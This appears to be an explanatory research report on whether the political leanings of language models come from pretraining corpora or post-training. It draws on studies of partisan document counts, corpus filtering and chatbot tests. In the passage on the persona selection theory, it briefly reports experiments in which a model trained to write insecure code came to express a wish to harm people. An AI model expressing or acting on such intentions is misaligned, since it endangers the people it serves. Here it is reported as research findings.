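# Pretraining data as the source of political leanings in language models

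## Training stages and the competing explanations of political leaning

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are computer programs that produce text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Researchers who put political questions to these chatbots have mostly found answers somewhat left of centre. A common explanation is that developers first train the models on an enormous body of web pages, books and other documents that lean left, and the models pick up that leaning. This may be right, but developers do a good deal more training before anyone uses the chatbot, and the leaning could enter then instead.

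### From web text to chatbot

Pretraining is the first stage and by far the longest. Developers collect documents into a corpus and split it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that did come next. This lowers the sum of −log p(token | preceding tokens) over the whole corpus. The sum has no term for truth or balance, so a token in a newspaper editorial counts the same as a token in an angry reply beneath it.

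Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does not yet behave like an assistant. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) gave sentence openings to the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. The model continued "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege", and "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people". Both continuations are plausible, but different sorts of author would write them.

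Post-training is all the training that turns a base model into an assistant, or chat version. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect requests with good example answers and train the model to imitate the answers, again by predicting the next token. Next comes preference optimisation, in which a person or another AI model compares two answers to the same request and rates one higher, and training shifts probability towards the higher-rated answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a separate reward model to predict the ratings and then train the assistant to score well on it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same objective without the separate reward model.

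That shared objective has a consequence for politics. It favours well-rated answers but also penalises the model for moving away from its own starting point. Suppose a question has one left-leaning and one right-leaning answer. The ideal solution is then:

log-odds after = log-odds before + (r_left − r_right) / β

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds of one answer over the other, so 0 means no preference. The r terms are the rewards for the two answers, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The model's initial preference carries over, and the rewards add to it or subtract from it. Real training only approximates this. "Before" normally means the model after SFT, which may already differ from the base model.

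The best-documented example of how training is divided between stages is Olmo 3, a family of models whose training data the Allen Institute for AI has published in full. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that training the larger model took about 56 days, some 47 for the base model and 9 for post-training. The main pretraining run covered 5.5 trillion tokens. It was followed by a short "midtraining" stage, on text the developers had selected to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and then a stage for handling long documents. Post-training consisted of SFT, DPO and finally reinforcement learning.

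Midtraining makes the source of a political leaning slightly harder to identify. It still uses next-token prediction, and people still call the result a base model, but the Olmo developers included instruction data in it to prepare the model for post-training. A leaning in a recent base model therefore need not come from the open web.

### What a political leaning is

A model's political leaning is a consistent tilt towards one side in its answers to many questions, and implies nothing about belief. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, compare this to how political scientists place legislators by their votes without claiming to observe their convictions. They also avoid the word "bias", because it implies a departure from a neutral point that nobody has defined.

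The comparison with legislators is limited because a person's political views usually stay the same when a question is reworded, while a model's answers can shift with the wording, the role the user assigns to it and technical settings. Any measured leaning is therefore specific to the way the model was asked. Average scores can also mislead. When Aldahoul and colleagues tested 43 models on congressional bills, Supreme Court cases and survey questions, they found that the apparently moderate overall scores were averages of strongly partisan positions that offset one another. A single model could be to the left of committed Democrats on one topic and to the right of committed Republicans on another.

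Placing political views on a single left-right axis loses information, as most researchers who do it admit. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, call the axis a simplification and also score eight separate policy issues, including migration, welfare, and law and order. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, conclude that single-axis tests are insufficient. The axis is also often based on American politics. Opposing the death penalty counts as left-wing in the United States, but most conservative parties in Western Europe oppose it too, so the same answers from a model could look left-wing in Ohio and unremarkable in Denmark.

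### The Washington Post test

In June 2026 the Washington Post asked six leading models political questions written by researchers and told them to answer in 30 words. A reporter then marked whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. The shares below come from Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*, and the model versions come from The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

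| Model | Left only | Right only | Both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% | 0% | 93% |

GPT-5.5's single right-only answer counts as 3%, so each model was asked only about thirty questions, and Grok gave just two more left-only answers than right-only ones. Still, no model leaned right, not even Arya, which Gab markets as a chatbot with Christian and conservative values. The Decoder suggests that Grok leans left because xAI trained it on the same data as its rivals, or on their outputs. If the companies' training data is that similar, it could explain why all six models lean the same way, but not why the left-only share ranges from 7% to 80%.

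Critics objected mainly to the 30-word limit, which leaves little room for a second point of view. One critic reran the test on GPT-5.5 and Claude and got results close to the Post's with the original instructions. Without the word limit, the share of left-only answers fell to 62% for GPT-5.5 and 17% for Claude. Without any of the Post's style instructions, it fell to 34% and 9%. Some questions were also odd choices, such as whether the United States should conquer new territory by force. Only Gemini offered an argument in favour. When the critic dropped questions where few of a party's voters hold the position the Post assigned to their side, GPT-5.5 gave left-only answers 16% of the time and Claude never did.

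The 30-word format clearly exaggerates the leaning but does not seem to create it. On the same reduced set of questions, about 73% of GPT-5.5's answers still showed some preference for the left-leaning side, usually after mentioning the other side fairly. AI models scored the answers in the rerun, with spot checks by hand.

Tam raises a related objection to the many studies that make models agree or disagree with fixed statements. These questionnaires rule out a balanced answer, so the left lean may be an artefact of the forced choice. This is a fair reason to doubt the measured size of the lean, but a less persuasive reason to dismiss it altogether, because a model with no lean should scatter its forced choices across both sides, and the choices in these studies mostly fall on one.

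In the experiment behind Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans compared anonymised answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. They rated Google's models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted, which matches the two ends of the Post's table a year later. The Post's percentages describe the chatbots of mid-2026, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now offer newer models than the ones it tested.

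### Inheritance, installation and selection

The simplest explanation for the leaning is that the training corpus leans left and the model reproduces that leaning. Meta gave a version of this explanation when it released its Llama 4 models in April 2025. It wrote in *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) that leading models have historically leaned left on debated topics, and that "This is due to the types of training data available on the internet." Meta offered no measurement of the data to support this claim. Outsiders cannot easily measure the data either, because Meta has not disclosed the main public datasets behind Llama 4, for which Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* gives it a score of 0. The experts in Axios' *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025) also attributed much of the leaning to training data, particularly the weight of American English in it, but thought the full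 picture was more complex.

Meta reported that Llama 4 answered with a strong political lean half as often as Llama 3.3 on a set of contentious topics. Both models learned from internet text, so either Meta changed the data mixture a great deal or something other than internet text strongly affects political lean.

If models inherit their political leaning from pretraining data, the base model should already lean in the same direction as the corpus, and on the same issues. Ceron and colleagues report roughly this pattern. Most documents in the corpora they sampled were politically neutral, but left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every corpus, and most base models also leaned left. They acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. It cannot show that a different corpus would have produced a different leaning.

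The rival account, installation, is that the base model has no consistent leaning and post-training adds one through the example answers, the raters' preferences or the developer's written rules. If this is right, base models should be near neutral, chat versions should lean, and differences between companies should track their post-training more than their corpora. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, found something similar for attitudes to countries. They compared seven base models with their chat versions. Six of the base models were close to neutral between countries, and post-training moved six of the seven families in the direction one would expect from the developer's home country or region. However, favouring China over Japan differs from favouring Democrats over Republicans, so the result may not carry over.

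*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that the usual aims of post-training, making a model helpful, honest and harmless, overlap with left-leaning principles. On this view, a developer who never mentions politics would still end up with a left-leaning assistant, even without intending to. The argument rests on a list of traits that supposedly distinguish left from right, and many conservatives would dispute that honesty or avoiding harm is distinctively left-wing.

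The remaining possibility is selection, in which both stages contribute. Pretraining on text by millions of authors teaches a model to write in many political voices, and post-training selects one. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) sets out the general theory, in which a base model is something like an author who can write many characters, or personas, and post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. Tam's base model fits this description. It completed a sentence about the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, in the foundation's own voice, and one about the American Civil Liberties Union as if the union were writing, using "we". The chat version described both organisations from outside.

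The theory also suggests how a leaning could arise without political training. Marks and colleagues point to experiments in which training a model to write insecure code led it to express a wish to harm people, apparently because the two traits go together in the characters it had learned. Similarly, rewarding courteous and cautious answers might also teach the model the opinions of people who tend to write that way in the corpus. Pretraining data would then matter a great deal, but through a link between tone and opinion that a count of left-leaning and right-leaning documents could miss.

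The three accounts can all be partly true, and base models are the obvious place to tell them apart. The most common observation is that base models score near the centre on political questionnaires. This counts against a strong form of inheritance, but it fits both installation, in which the base model has no leaning, and selection, in which its left- and right-leaning answers cancel out. Near-centre scores might even hide an inherited leaning, because base models follow instructions poorly and often give erratic answers. Bladon and Bent concede that their near-neutral base models may hold preferences that multiple-choice questions fail to bring out. To separate installation from selection, a researcher has to record how much a base model's answers vary between prompts, as well as their average. Inheritance can be tested more directly by changing the corpus, keeping the post-training the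 same and seeing whether the leaning changes.

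## How much political text training corpora contain, and which way it leans

The companies behind the best-known chatbots keep their training data private, so outsiders can count political text only in the corpora of open models. Ceron and colleagues have made the broadest count so far. The first version of their study covered only OLMo 2. The latest version adds its successor, Olmo 3, as well as Falcon 2 from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and Pythia from the research group EleutherAI. The researchers picked model families whose corpora do not overlap, so that shared training files could not explain why two models resembled each other.

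Olmo 3 was trained on the Dolma 3 corpus during main pretraining and on Dolmino 3 during midtraining. Falcon 2 was trained mainly on RefinedWeb, a filtered collection of web pages. Pythia was trained on the Pile, an older mixture of web pages, books, academic papers and code. The study also covers Olmo 3's SFT and DPO data.

### Sampling and labelling

These corpora are too large to read in full; the main one for OLMo 2 takes up 22.4 terabytes. Ceron and colleagues therefore used reservoir sampling, which passes through a collection once and gives every document the same chance of selection. They drew about 300,000 documents from OLMo 2's main corpus. With a sample that size, chance affects the percentages by less than a tenth of a point, and labelling is a much bigger source of error.

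Two language models, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B and Google's Gemma4-31B, labelled the documents. The prompt described "left" as a clear lean towards Democratic or progressive viewpoints and "right" as a clear lean towards Republican or conservative ones. Its instructions were to consider partisan vocabulary (such as "estate tax" against "death tax"), agreement with each party's positions, and what a document emphasises or omits. If one model labelled a document left or right and the other labelled it neutral, it counted as partisan. If one labelled it left and the other right, Gemma's label was used.

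The researchers validated the labels using news articles that two experts with postgraduate degrees had placed on a seven-point scale, with a third person settling disagreements. The set contained 1,148 left-leaning articles, 1,148 neutral ones and 627 right-leaning ones. Each model identified only about half of the left-leaning articles but around 70% of the right-leaning ones, and labelled most of the articles it missed as neutral. When a model labelled an article left-leaning, the experts agreed about 86% of the time. Smaller classifiers that the researchers trained specifically for the task did worse.

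The uneven miss rate suggests that the counts understate the left-leaning share. If the same rates held in Dolma 3, and there were no false alarms, the measured left-to-right ratio of 1.77 would rise to about 2.5. The miss rate may be uneven because the labelling models lean left themselves, and so label mildly left-leaning articles as neutral.

False alarms are a more awkward problem. Each model labelled roughly one in ten neutral news articles as partisan, and the rule for combining their labels lets more of these errors through. These errors should be much rarer on recipes or computer code, but neutral text is so abundant that a false-alarm rate of 2% would account for nearly a third of the documents labelled political in Dolma 3. The total amount of political text is therefore quite uncertain, and the ratio would also shift if the false alarms fell mostly on one side.

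### The counts

Across the six datasets, there are between 1.66 and 6.28 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one.

| Dataset | Use | Left-to-right ratio | Left-leaning share of partisan documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, main pretraining | 1.77 | 64% |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, midtraining | 1.66 | 62% |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 2.27 | 69% |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 2.55 | 72% |
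| SFT data | Olmo 3, post-training | 6.28 | 86% |
| DPO data | Olmo 3, post-training | 4.46 | 82% |

In the Dolma 3 corpus, 3.84% of documents lean left, 2.17% lean right and the remaining 94% are neutral. If political documents are of average length, Olmo 3's main pretraining run of 5.5 trillion tokens still included about 210 billion tokens of left-leaning text and 120 billion of right-leaning text. A model trained on this has plenty of text from which to learn to write like a conservative, as the selection account requires.

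Pretraining data is also less politically imbalanced than many chatbots' answers. More than a third of the partisan documents in Dolma 3 lean right, but in the Washington Post's test, only 3% of GPT-5.5's answers were purely right-leaning. OpenAI's corpus may differ from Dolma 3, and the Post's format exaggerated the lean. But if the two corpora are at all similar, the proportions in the data cannot by themselves explain the chatbot's answers, and some later step must strengthen the majority view.

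Counting documents gives a one-line comment the same weight as a book, but a book contributes far more tokens to pretraining. Developers may also repeat some sources more often than others. Document counts don't show whether right-leaning documents in Dolma 3 are longer on average than left-leaning ones. If they were twice as long, the two sides would be close to equal in tokens.

The post-training data contain a smaller share of political documents than the pretraining corpora, about 2.5% against an average of 5.4%, but those documents are much more one-sided. In the SFT data for OLMo 2, the classifier labelled 2,863 documents as left-leaning and 242 as right-leaning, out of more than 193,000. Many of the political documents in these datasets are exchanges in which an assistant discusses stereotypes, inclusion or respect for others. Labelling such answers left-leaning is defensible, but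 they are rather different from partisan journalism, and a developer could easily add them for politeness or safety without thinking about politics. These counts do not show how much the skew changes the finished model.

### Counting by news outlet

Ceron and colleagues also tried to confirm the lean without relying on the classifier's left-right labels. They labelled 94 news outlets from their validation set as left-leaning or right-leaning, according to which label the experts had given to more of the outlet's articles. They then matched these outlets to the web addresses in three pretraining corpora. Left-leaning outlets supplied 1.09% of the documents in Dolma 3, and right-leaning outlets 0.20%. In RefinedWeb the figures were 1.34% and 0.22%. In each of the three corpora, left-leaning outlets accounted for between 80% and 86% of the matched documents.

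This support is weaker than it looks, because 74 of the 94 outlets on the list (79%) lean left, so left-leaning outlets would dominate the matches even if every outlet contributed the same number of documents. The list may represent online news fairly, or it may reflect which outlets the validation set happened to include. The check also depends partly on the classifier, because the researchers restricted it to documents that the classifier had already marked as left or right.

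A study using a different set of outlet ratings reached a different result, with the two sides almost level and the right slightly ahead. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, examined FineWeb, another filtered web corpus, with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades news outlets for slant and accuracy. Between the 2020 and 2025 releases, the share of text from strongly partisan right-wing sources rose from 19.3% to 24.8%, and the share from strongly partisan left-wing sources rose from 18.9% to 22.4%. The paper does not make clear what total these percentages refer to, and they are implausibly high for a whole web corpus, so the comparison between the sides is more useful than the figures.

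The two results can both be correct. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti counted strongly partisan outlets, while Ceron and colleagues counted any text with a clear lean, including text from moderate outlets and sites that do not publish news. A corpus could contain equal amounts of strongly partisan journalism from each side and still have a surplus of mildly left-leaning text from universities, charities or magazines. An outlet's rating is also a crude guide to any one page, since partisan newspapers also publish football results. Classifying the text directly seems a better way to estimate what a model learns, despite its errors, but the near-parity by outlet is evidence against the view that the web consists mostly of left-wing news.

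### How the lean varies by subject

Left-leaning and right-leaning documents share many subjects, including the federal government, climate protection and relations with China. Ceron and colleagues found that left-leaning documents focus more on the rights of racial and sexual minorities, gender equality, renewable energy and affordable housing, while right-leaning documents focus more on markets, taxation, Christianity, gun laws and abortion law. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found a similar division in FineWeb between websites shared on Twitter mostly by Democrats and those shared mostly by Republicans. "Climate" and "change" appeared together unusually often on the Democratic side, and "Jesus" and "God" did so on the Republican side.

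The neutral documents include political reporting that the classifier judged balanced, as well as text that has nothing to do with politics. In a sample of 30,000 of these documents from all six datasets, large clusters consisted of casual conversation, programming exercises and arithmetic, and about 2% of the sample fell into a cluster on government and elections.

*From Data to Model in Bias* (2026) examines political lean by topic in C4, a filtered web corpus that Google used for several of its earlier models. A language model scored documents on 15 contentious topics from several political perspectives. Equivalence tests checked whether each topic's average score was close enough to zero to count as neutral, a stricter standard than failing to detect a lean. C4 leaned clearly left on social and cultural topics such as gender equality, LGBTQ rights and abortion, and was fairly balanced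 on economic ones.

OwnYourAI's *Unveiling Political Bias in C4*, a vendor's summary of the paper, puts the left-leaning share at 73% of topics, or 11 of the 15, and reports that the documents supported the policy or cause in question on 80% of topics. People often write about causes they favour, and several of the topics are progressive causes, so a general habit of writing in support of one's subject could look like a left-wing stance. But that habit cannot be the whole explanation, because documents about the death penalty mostly opposed it.

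The summary also shows that how political a lean a text appears to have can depend on the reader. When four personas scored the same editorial on tax reform, one placed it slightly left of centre, at −0.2, and two placed it well to the right, at 0.6. Ceron and colleagues did not vary the reader's politics, so their labels do not show this kind of disagreement.

The two studies conflict on economics. OwnYourAI reports that C4's documents on the free market leaned right and supported it. Ceron and colleagues found opposition to free-market policies in every dataset. In their sample from OLMo 2's main corpus, 2,134 documents opposed such policies and 681 supported them. The studies may disagree partly because they chose documents differently. A search for texts about "the free market" will tend to find its advocates, while Ceron and colleagues' category includes deregulation and privatisation,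 so it includes complaints about the sale of a local water company. Both studies found left-leaning majorities on gender equality and the environment, so that finding is better supported than any claim about economics.

### Matching models to their corpora

Ceron and colleagues tested whether models' answers lean the same way as their training data. They had a language model record whether documents supported or opposed policies on eight issues. On 200 hand-labelled documents per issue, the classifiers they tested reached an average precision of just under 0.8. They then put policy statements to the models and scored the answers the same way. The documents and the models' answers mostly leaned the same way, towards a larger welfare state, environmental protection, an open foreign policy and a liberal society, and against free-market economics, budget cuts and restrictions on migration.

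They measured the match with Pearson's correlation coefficient, r, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they have no linear relationship.

| Model | Training data | r | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 base | Dolma 3 | 0.92 | 0.62 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3 base | Dolmino 3 | 0.91 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
| Olmo 3 after SFT | SFT data | 0.96 | 0.80 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3 after DPO | DPO data | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
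| Falcon 2 | RefinedWeb | 0.88 | 0.46 to 0.98 |
| Pythia | The Pile | 0.66 | −0.09 to 0.93 |

The average correlation is 0.88, including 0.93 for the final version of Olmo 3. Pythia's correlation is not statistically significant, which the researchers attribute to its many invalid answers. The base version of Olmo 3 already matches its pretraining data about as well as the later versions match theirs. This seems to be good evidence that the leaning exists before post-training begins.

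These correlations are less informative than they look. Each rests on only eight points, which is why the intervals are so wide. The left-leaning position is to support the policy on four of the issues and to oppose it on the other four, so any consistently left-leaning respondent and any left-leaning corpus will both have positive scores on the first four and negative scores on the rest. Their scores will correlate strongly even if the two have nothing else in common.

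If a respondent gave the left-leaning answer equally strongly on all eight issues, their scores would still correlate at about 0.93 with OLMo 2's main corpus. This figure uses the corpus's published counts to calculate the share of supporting documents among those that take a side. Olmo 3's base model reaches 0.92 with its own, newer corpus. The high correlations therefore confirm that the data and the models both lean left, but provide little evidence about whether a model leans furthest left on the issues where its corpus does.

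Law and order is the issue with the weakest stance in most of the datasets, and most of the models have a weak stance on it too. But the stance classifiers were least precise on this issue, and random errors would pull a corpus's score towards zero. Correlation also doesn't measure the size of a lean, so a corpus with mild majorities and a model with extreme opinions could have a correlation of 1.

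### Supreme Court cases and survey respondents

In *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025) built a more demanding test, with more questions and a comparison with left-leaning people as well as left-leaning text. They used 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion, gun control and voting rights. Political scientists had already asked between 1,500 and 2,158 Americans about each case and recorded which respondents were Democrats and which were Republicans. Xu and colleagues put the same questions to eight chat models, 30 times per case with varied wording.

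They also estimated where five pretraining corpora stood on each case. They searched for documents using keywords and the parties' names, and had Llama 3 70B rate each document's support for the ruling from 1 to 5. The ratings agreed reasonably well with a human reader's (rank correlation 0.68). But Llama 3 70B was also one of the eight models tested, so any quirk in how it reads a case could affect both its own answers and the corpus ratings they were compared with.

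Two chat versions of the first OLMo model correlated with Dolma, their training corpus, at 0.57 and 0.63. Both matched Dolma significantly better than the survey respondents. This is more persuasive than the eight-issue result, because a model that answered like a typical Democrat would have matched the Democrats better. The result does not hold for every model. Llama 3 70B correlated at 0.53 with RedPajama, a public approximation of its training data, and at 0.48 with Democratic respondents, a difference that could easily be chance.

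Models also match corpora they may not have trained on. GPT-4o and Google's Gemma correlated significantly with Dolma, RedPajama and a third web corpus, OSCAR, although neither OpenAI nor Google has disclosed its training data. GPT-4o matched these corpora better than it matched people. BLOOMZ, a multilingual model whose training data included a version of OSCAR, did not correlate significantly with any of the three. Xu and colleagues suggest that its non-English training text may be responsible. A close match with a corpus is therefore poor evidence that a model acquired its opinions from that corpus in particular.

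Large web corpora have similar politics. Across the four pretraining corpora in the study by Ceron and colleagues, the stances on the eight issues correlate with one another at an average of 0.96, and at 0.997 for RefinedWeb and the Pile. The study used model families whose corpora share no files, but the corpora still have similar politics, largely because developers collect and filter much the same parts of the web. If a researcher swapped the corpora, comparing Falcon 2 with the Pile and Pythia with RefinedWeb, the correlations between models and corpora would barely change.

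This similarity is compatible with models inheriting their political leanings from their training data, but it leaves researchers without the variation they would need to separate the effect of the data from the effect of anything else the models share.

Neither study altered a corpus, so post-training could still be a source of the lean in chat versions. Xu and colleagues found no significant correlation between OLMo's answers and its post-training data. However, only 15 of the 32 cases had any relevant documents in the supervised fine-tuning data, and only 10 had any in the preference data, so the null result provides almost no evidence about the influence of post-training.

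A base model learns only from its corpus, so in one sense its political leaning must come from there. It is much less clear whether the leaning comes from the surplus of left-leaning documents. The neutral text, which makes up about 94% of Dolma 3, might matter more, for instance if encyclopedias and government websites treat environmental protection as an ordinary aim of policy. In Olmo 3, the instruction data in midtraining might also contribute.

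Of the pretraining corpora, the Pile has the highest ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning text, but Pythia, which was trained on it, had the least consistent lean of the models in the study. Pythia had no statistically significant stance on four of the eight issues and slightly favoured restrictions on migration. If the surplus of left-leaning text caused the models' left lean, Pythia should have been the most left-leaning. However, Pythia is also the oldest of the models and often failed to give a usable answer.

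## How news and forum text gets into a corpus or is left out

Developers of open corpora choose web pages for their language and quality, without any stated political aim. The surplus of left-leaning text must come from the people who write online, or from selection steps that have political side effects. Those steps are similar for most corpora. A program called a crawler follows links and saves the pages it finds. Filters discard pages that are in the wrong language, come from blocked sites or look like junk. A classifier may then score the quality of the remaining pages, another program removes near-copies, and the developers decide how much weight to give each source.

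Most open corpora start from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of web pages that goes back to 2008. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the topics and languages in a recent release resemble those of the million most visited websites, except that the release contains less pornography and more German. This result gives no sign that the crawl itself distorts the web very much, though they did not compare political views.

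### Who writes, and what Reddit users link to

Wikipedia's editors are disproportionately male and urban, and a small number of them write most of the articles. On Reddit, a large collection of discussion forums, 43% of users in 2016 called themselves liberal and 19% conservative. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) gathered these figures in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* to show that a narrow group of people writes the standard training sources. The figures describe the writers and are weak evidence about the text, since a liberal Reddit user may write mainly about video games.

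OpenAI built WebText, the corpus behind GPT-2, from pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three upvotes. OpenAI never released WebText, so Gururangan and colleagues examined a public replica. In the replica, 1% of the 311,000 web domains supplied 75% of the documents. The BBC and the Guardian supplied the most, about 1.5% each, followed by the Washington Post, the New York Times, Reuters, HuffPost and CNN. The Daily Mail, the only clearly right-wing newspaper in the top ten, supplied half as many documents as the Guardian.

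Mainstream news ranks high even in corpora that ignore Reddit links. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, listed the leading sites in C4, which Google built from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot. Google's patent database came first, and the top 25 also included Wikipedia, the New York Times, the Los Angeles Times, Al Jazeera, scientific publishers and a website of stock tips. Big newspapers rank high simply because they have published so much text. About half of the pages that Dodge and colleagues sampled came from servers in the United States. India had only 3.4% as many pages as the United States, despite its huge number of English speakers.

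The current open corpora FineWeb, DCLM and Dolma 3 take most of their text from Common Crawl. Pages no longer need links or votes on Reddit to be included, though Reddit still has some influence over what counts as good writing.

### Language filters, blocklists and formatting rules

To enter C4, a page needed at least a 99% probability of being English. Google's filters also deleted lines that lacked closing punctuation or had fewer than three words, and discarded pages with fewer than five sentences. A news article passes these tests easily, but a forum thread full of one-line replies loses much of its text. This could have a political effect if people who write short replies differ politically from people who write long posts, but that is speculation.

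C4's filtering removed every page that contained any word on a blocklist of "bad" words, which was originally meant to keep a search engine's suggestions clean. Dodge and colleagues compared C4 with a version made without the blocklist. Their totals imply that it removed about 8% of documents but 21% of tokens, so the deleted pages were on average more than three times as long as the ones that survived. Long pages have more chances to contain a listed word, so long articles and discussions were especially likely to be removed.

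In a sample of 100,000 deleted documents, only 31% fell in clusters that were mostly sexual. Other clusters concerned medicine, law and politics. Among identity-related pages, those that mentioned sexual orientation were the most likely to be removed. In a manual check, 22% of the removed pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several were about same-sex relationships, including marriage. According to a statistical model of dialect, the list also removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6% in white-aligned English.

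These effects on topic and dialect were measured, but the political effect is a guess. The blocklist probably removed more left-leaning text than right-leaning text, because Black Americans vote mostly for Democrats and a calm article about same-sex marriage is more likely to support it than oppose it. But the list also includes slurs, so it would have removed hostile pages too. The finished C4 still leans left on LGBTQ rights, so the blocklist did not reverse the lean on that subject.

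Later developers have relied more on web addresses to filter pages. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a blocklist of 4.6 million domains, combined with a score for suspicious words in a page's address. Filtering by address should keep an ordinary newspaper's article about sexual health, but it can also remove an entire publication at once. A politically lopsided blocklist would be hard to notice in the finished corpus.

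FineWeb also begins with an address filter. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tests how corpus pipelines handle text meant to sabotage training. It lists FineWeb's later stages as language identification, rules against repetition and poor formatting, C4's quality rules, FineWeb's own additional quality filter, and the removal of near-duplicates. In its tests, C4's word list rejected about half the pages in one collection because they discussed sexual selection, a topic in evolutionary biology.

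### Quality classifiers

Formatting rules can't be used to separate well-written pages from dull ones, so OpenAI trained a classifier to do this for GPT-3. It was trained on examples of good text from Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had linked to, along with random pages from Common Crawl as examples of ordinary text. The classifier estimated the probability that a new page belonged with the good examples, so it measured quality by resemblance to those three sources.

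Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt this filter and used it to score 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers, which they could match to census and election data. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than those about food. Writing in the first or second person lowered the score by about 5 points. A filter like this increases the share of political text in a corpus and favours the impersonal style of news over that of forum posts.

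Articles from schools in wealthier, more educated or more urban areas also scored higher. When the analysis included the 2016 presidential vote, each additional 10 percentage points of Republican support in the county was associated with a score about 1.1 points lower, and the effects of home values and rural location were no longer significant. Gururangan and colleagues think that wealth and geography explain the pattern better than parents' politics does. They may well be right, but a filter that gives lower scores to rural writing will still keep less text from Republican areas.

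This small effect is the closest thing to a measured political effect of quality filtering, and it concerns where authors live rather than what they argue. Most school newspaper articles are about school life, so the result is not evidence that the filter gives conservative opinions lower scores. In a separate test, the filter scored articles from unreliable news outlets about as highly as articles from reliable ones. One unreliable outlet's article, which accused the German government of starving unvaccinated people to death, scored 0.93 out of 1. Partisan outlets that write in newspaper style would presumably pass as well.

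The newer classifiers are based on different standards of good writing. DCLM's developers used answers from Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" forum and example responses to instructions. *Anti-AI in the Wild* found that this classifier would have kept 89.7% of the output of Iocaine, a program that feeds nonsense to AI crawlers, although the pipeline's earlier filters removed all of it. For FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb, the company Hugging Face had a language model rate half a million excerpts for educational value, then trained a smaller model to rate the rest. If the language model rated one side's arguments as more educational, the subset would favor that side too. Repeating the school newspaper test on these classifiers would be an easy way to check whether they favor the same kinds of writing as the old filter.

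Ceron and colleagues argue that curation changes the strength of a corpus's political leanings more than their direction. The Pile and RefinedWeb, which they consider the least curated of their corpora, lean the same way as Dolma 3 on all eight policy issues but differ significantly from it in strength on foreign policy and free-market economics. However, these corpora also come from different years and sources. A better test would label the same crawl before and after each filter.

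The closest available comparison is between Dolma 3 and the more selective Dolmino 3. Partisan documents from the news outlets on Ceron and colleagues' list are about a tenth as common in Dolmino 3, for left-leaning and right-leaning outlets alike, yet the overall ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents barely changes. Dolmino 3 includes documents that do not come from web pages, which may explain part of the drop, but the comparison suggests that a corpus can lean left without much text from major news outlets.

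### Duplicates and source weights

Removing near-duplicates probably affects news more than most kinds of text, because hundreds of newspapers may print the same agency report. If the filter keeps only one copy, neutral agency reporting shrinks relative to opinion columns, which usually appear in one place. This is an inference from how newspapers work, and the size of the effect is unknown.

Weighting can matter much more. GPT-3's training mix was 60% filtered Common Crawl, 22% an expanded version of WebText, 16% books and 3% Wikipedia, according to Dodge and colleagues. The Common Crawl portion was many times larger than WebText, which was collected from Reddit links, so a typical WebText page appeared in training far more often than a typical Common Crawl page. Any political skew in Reddit users' choice of links was therefore given several times the weight. Olmo 3's developers instead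 sorted web pages by topic and quality and repeated the higher-scoring ones.

A count of political text can also miss sources that were added to the training data separately. RefinedWeb's developers excluded Wikipedia and other well-known sources because they planned to combine the dataset with curated collections. Ceron and colleagues list Reddit and the technology forum Hacker News among Falcon 2's training data, but they measured political leaning only in RefinedWeb, so their figures for Falcon 2 leave out forum text that the model learned from.

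### Which sites keep AI crawlers out

Filters and weights can only be applied to pages that a crawler has fetched. Since 2023, many publishers have refused crawlers access, mainly through robots.txt, a public file in which a website lists the crawlers it does not want. Compliance is voluntary, but Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite tests in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed the file.

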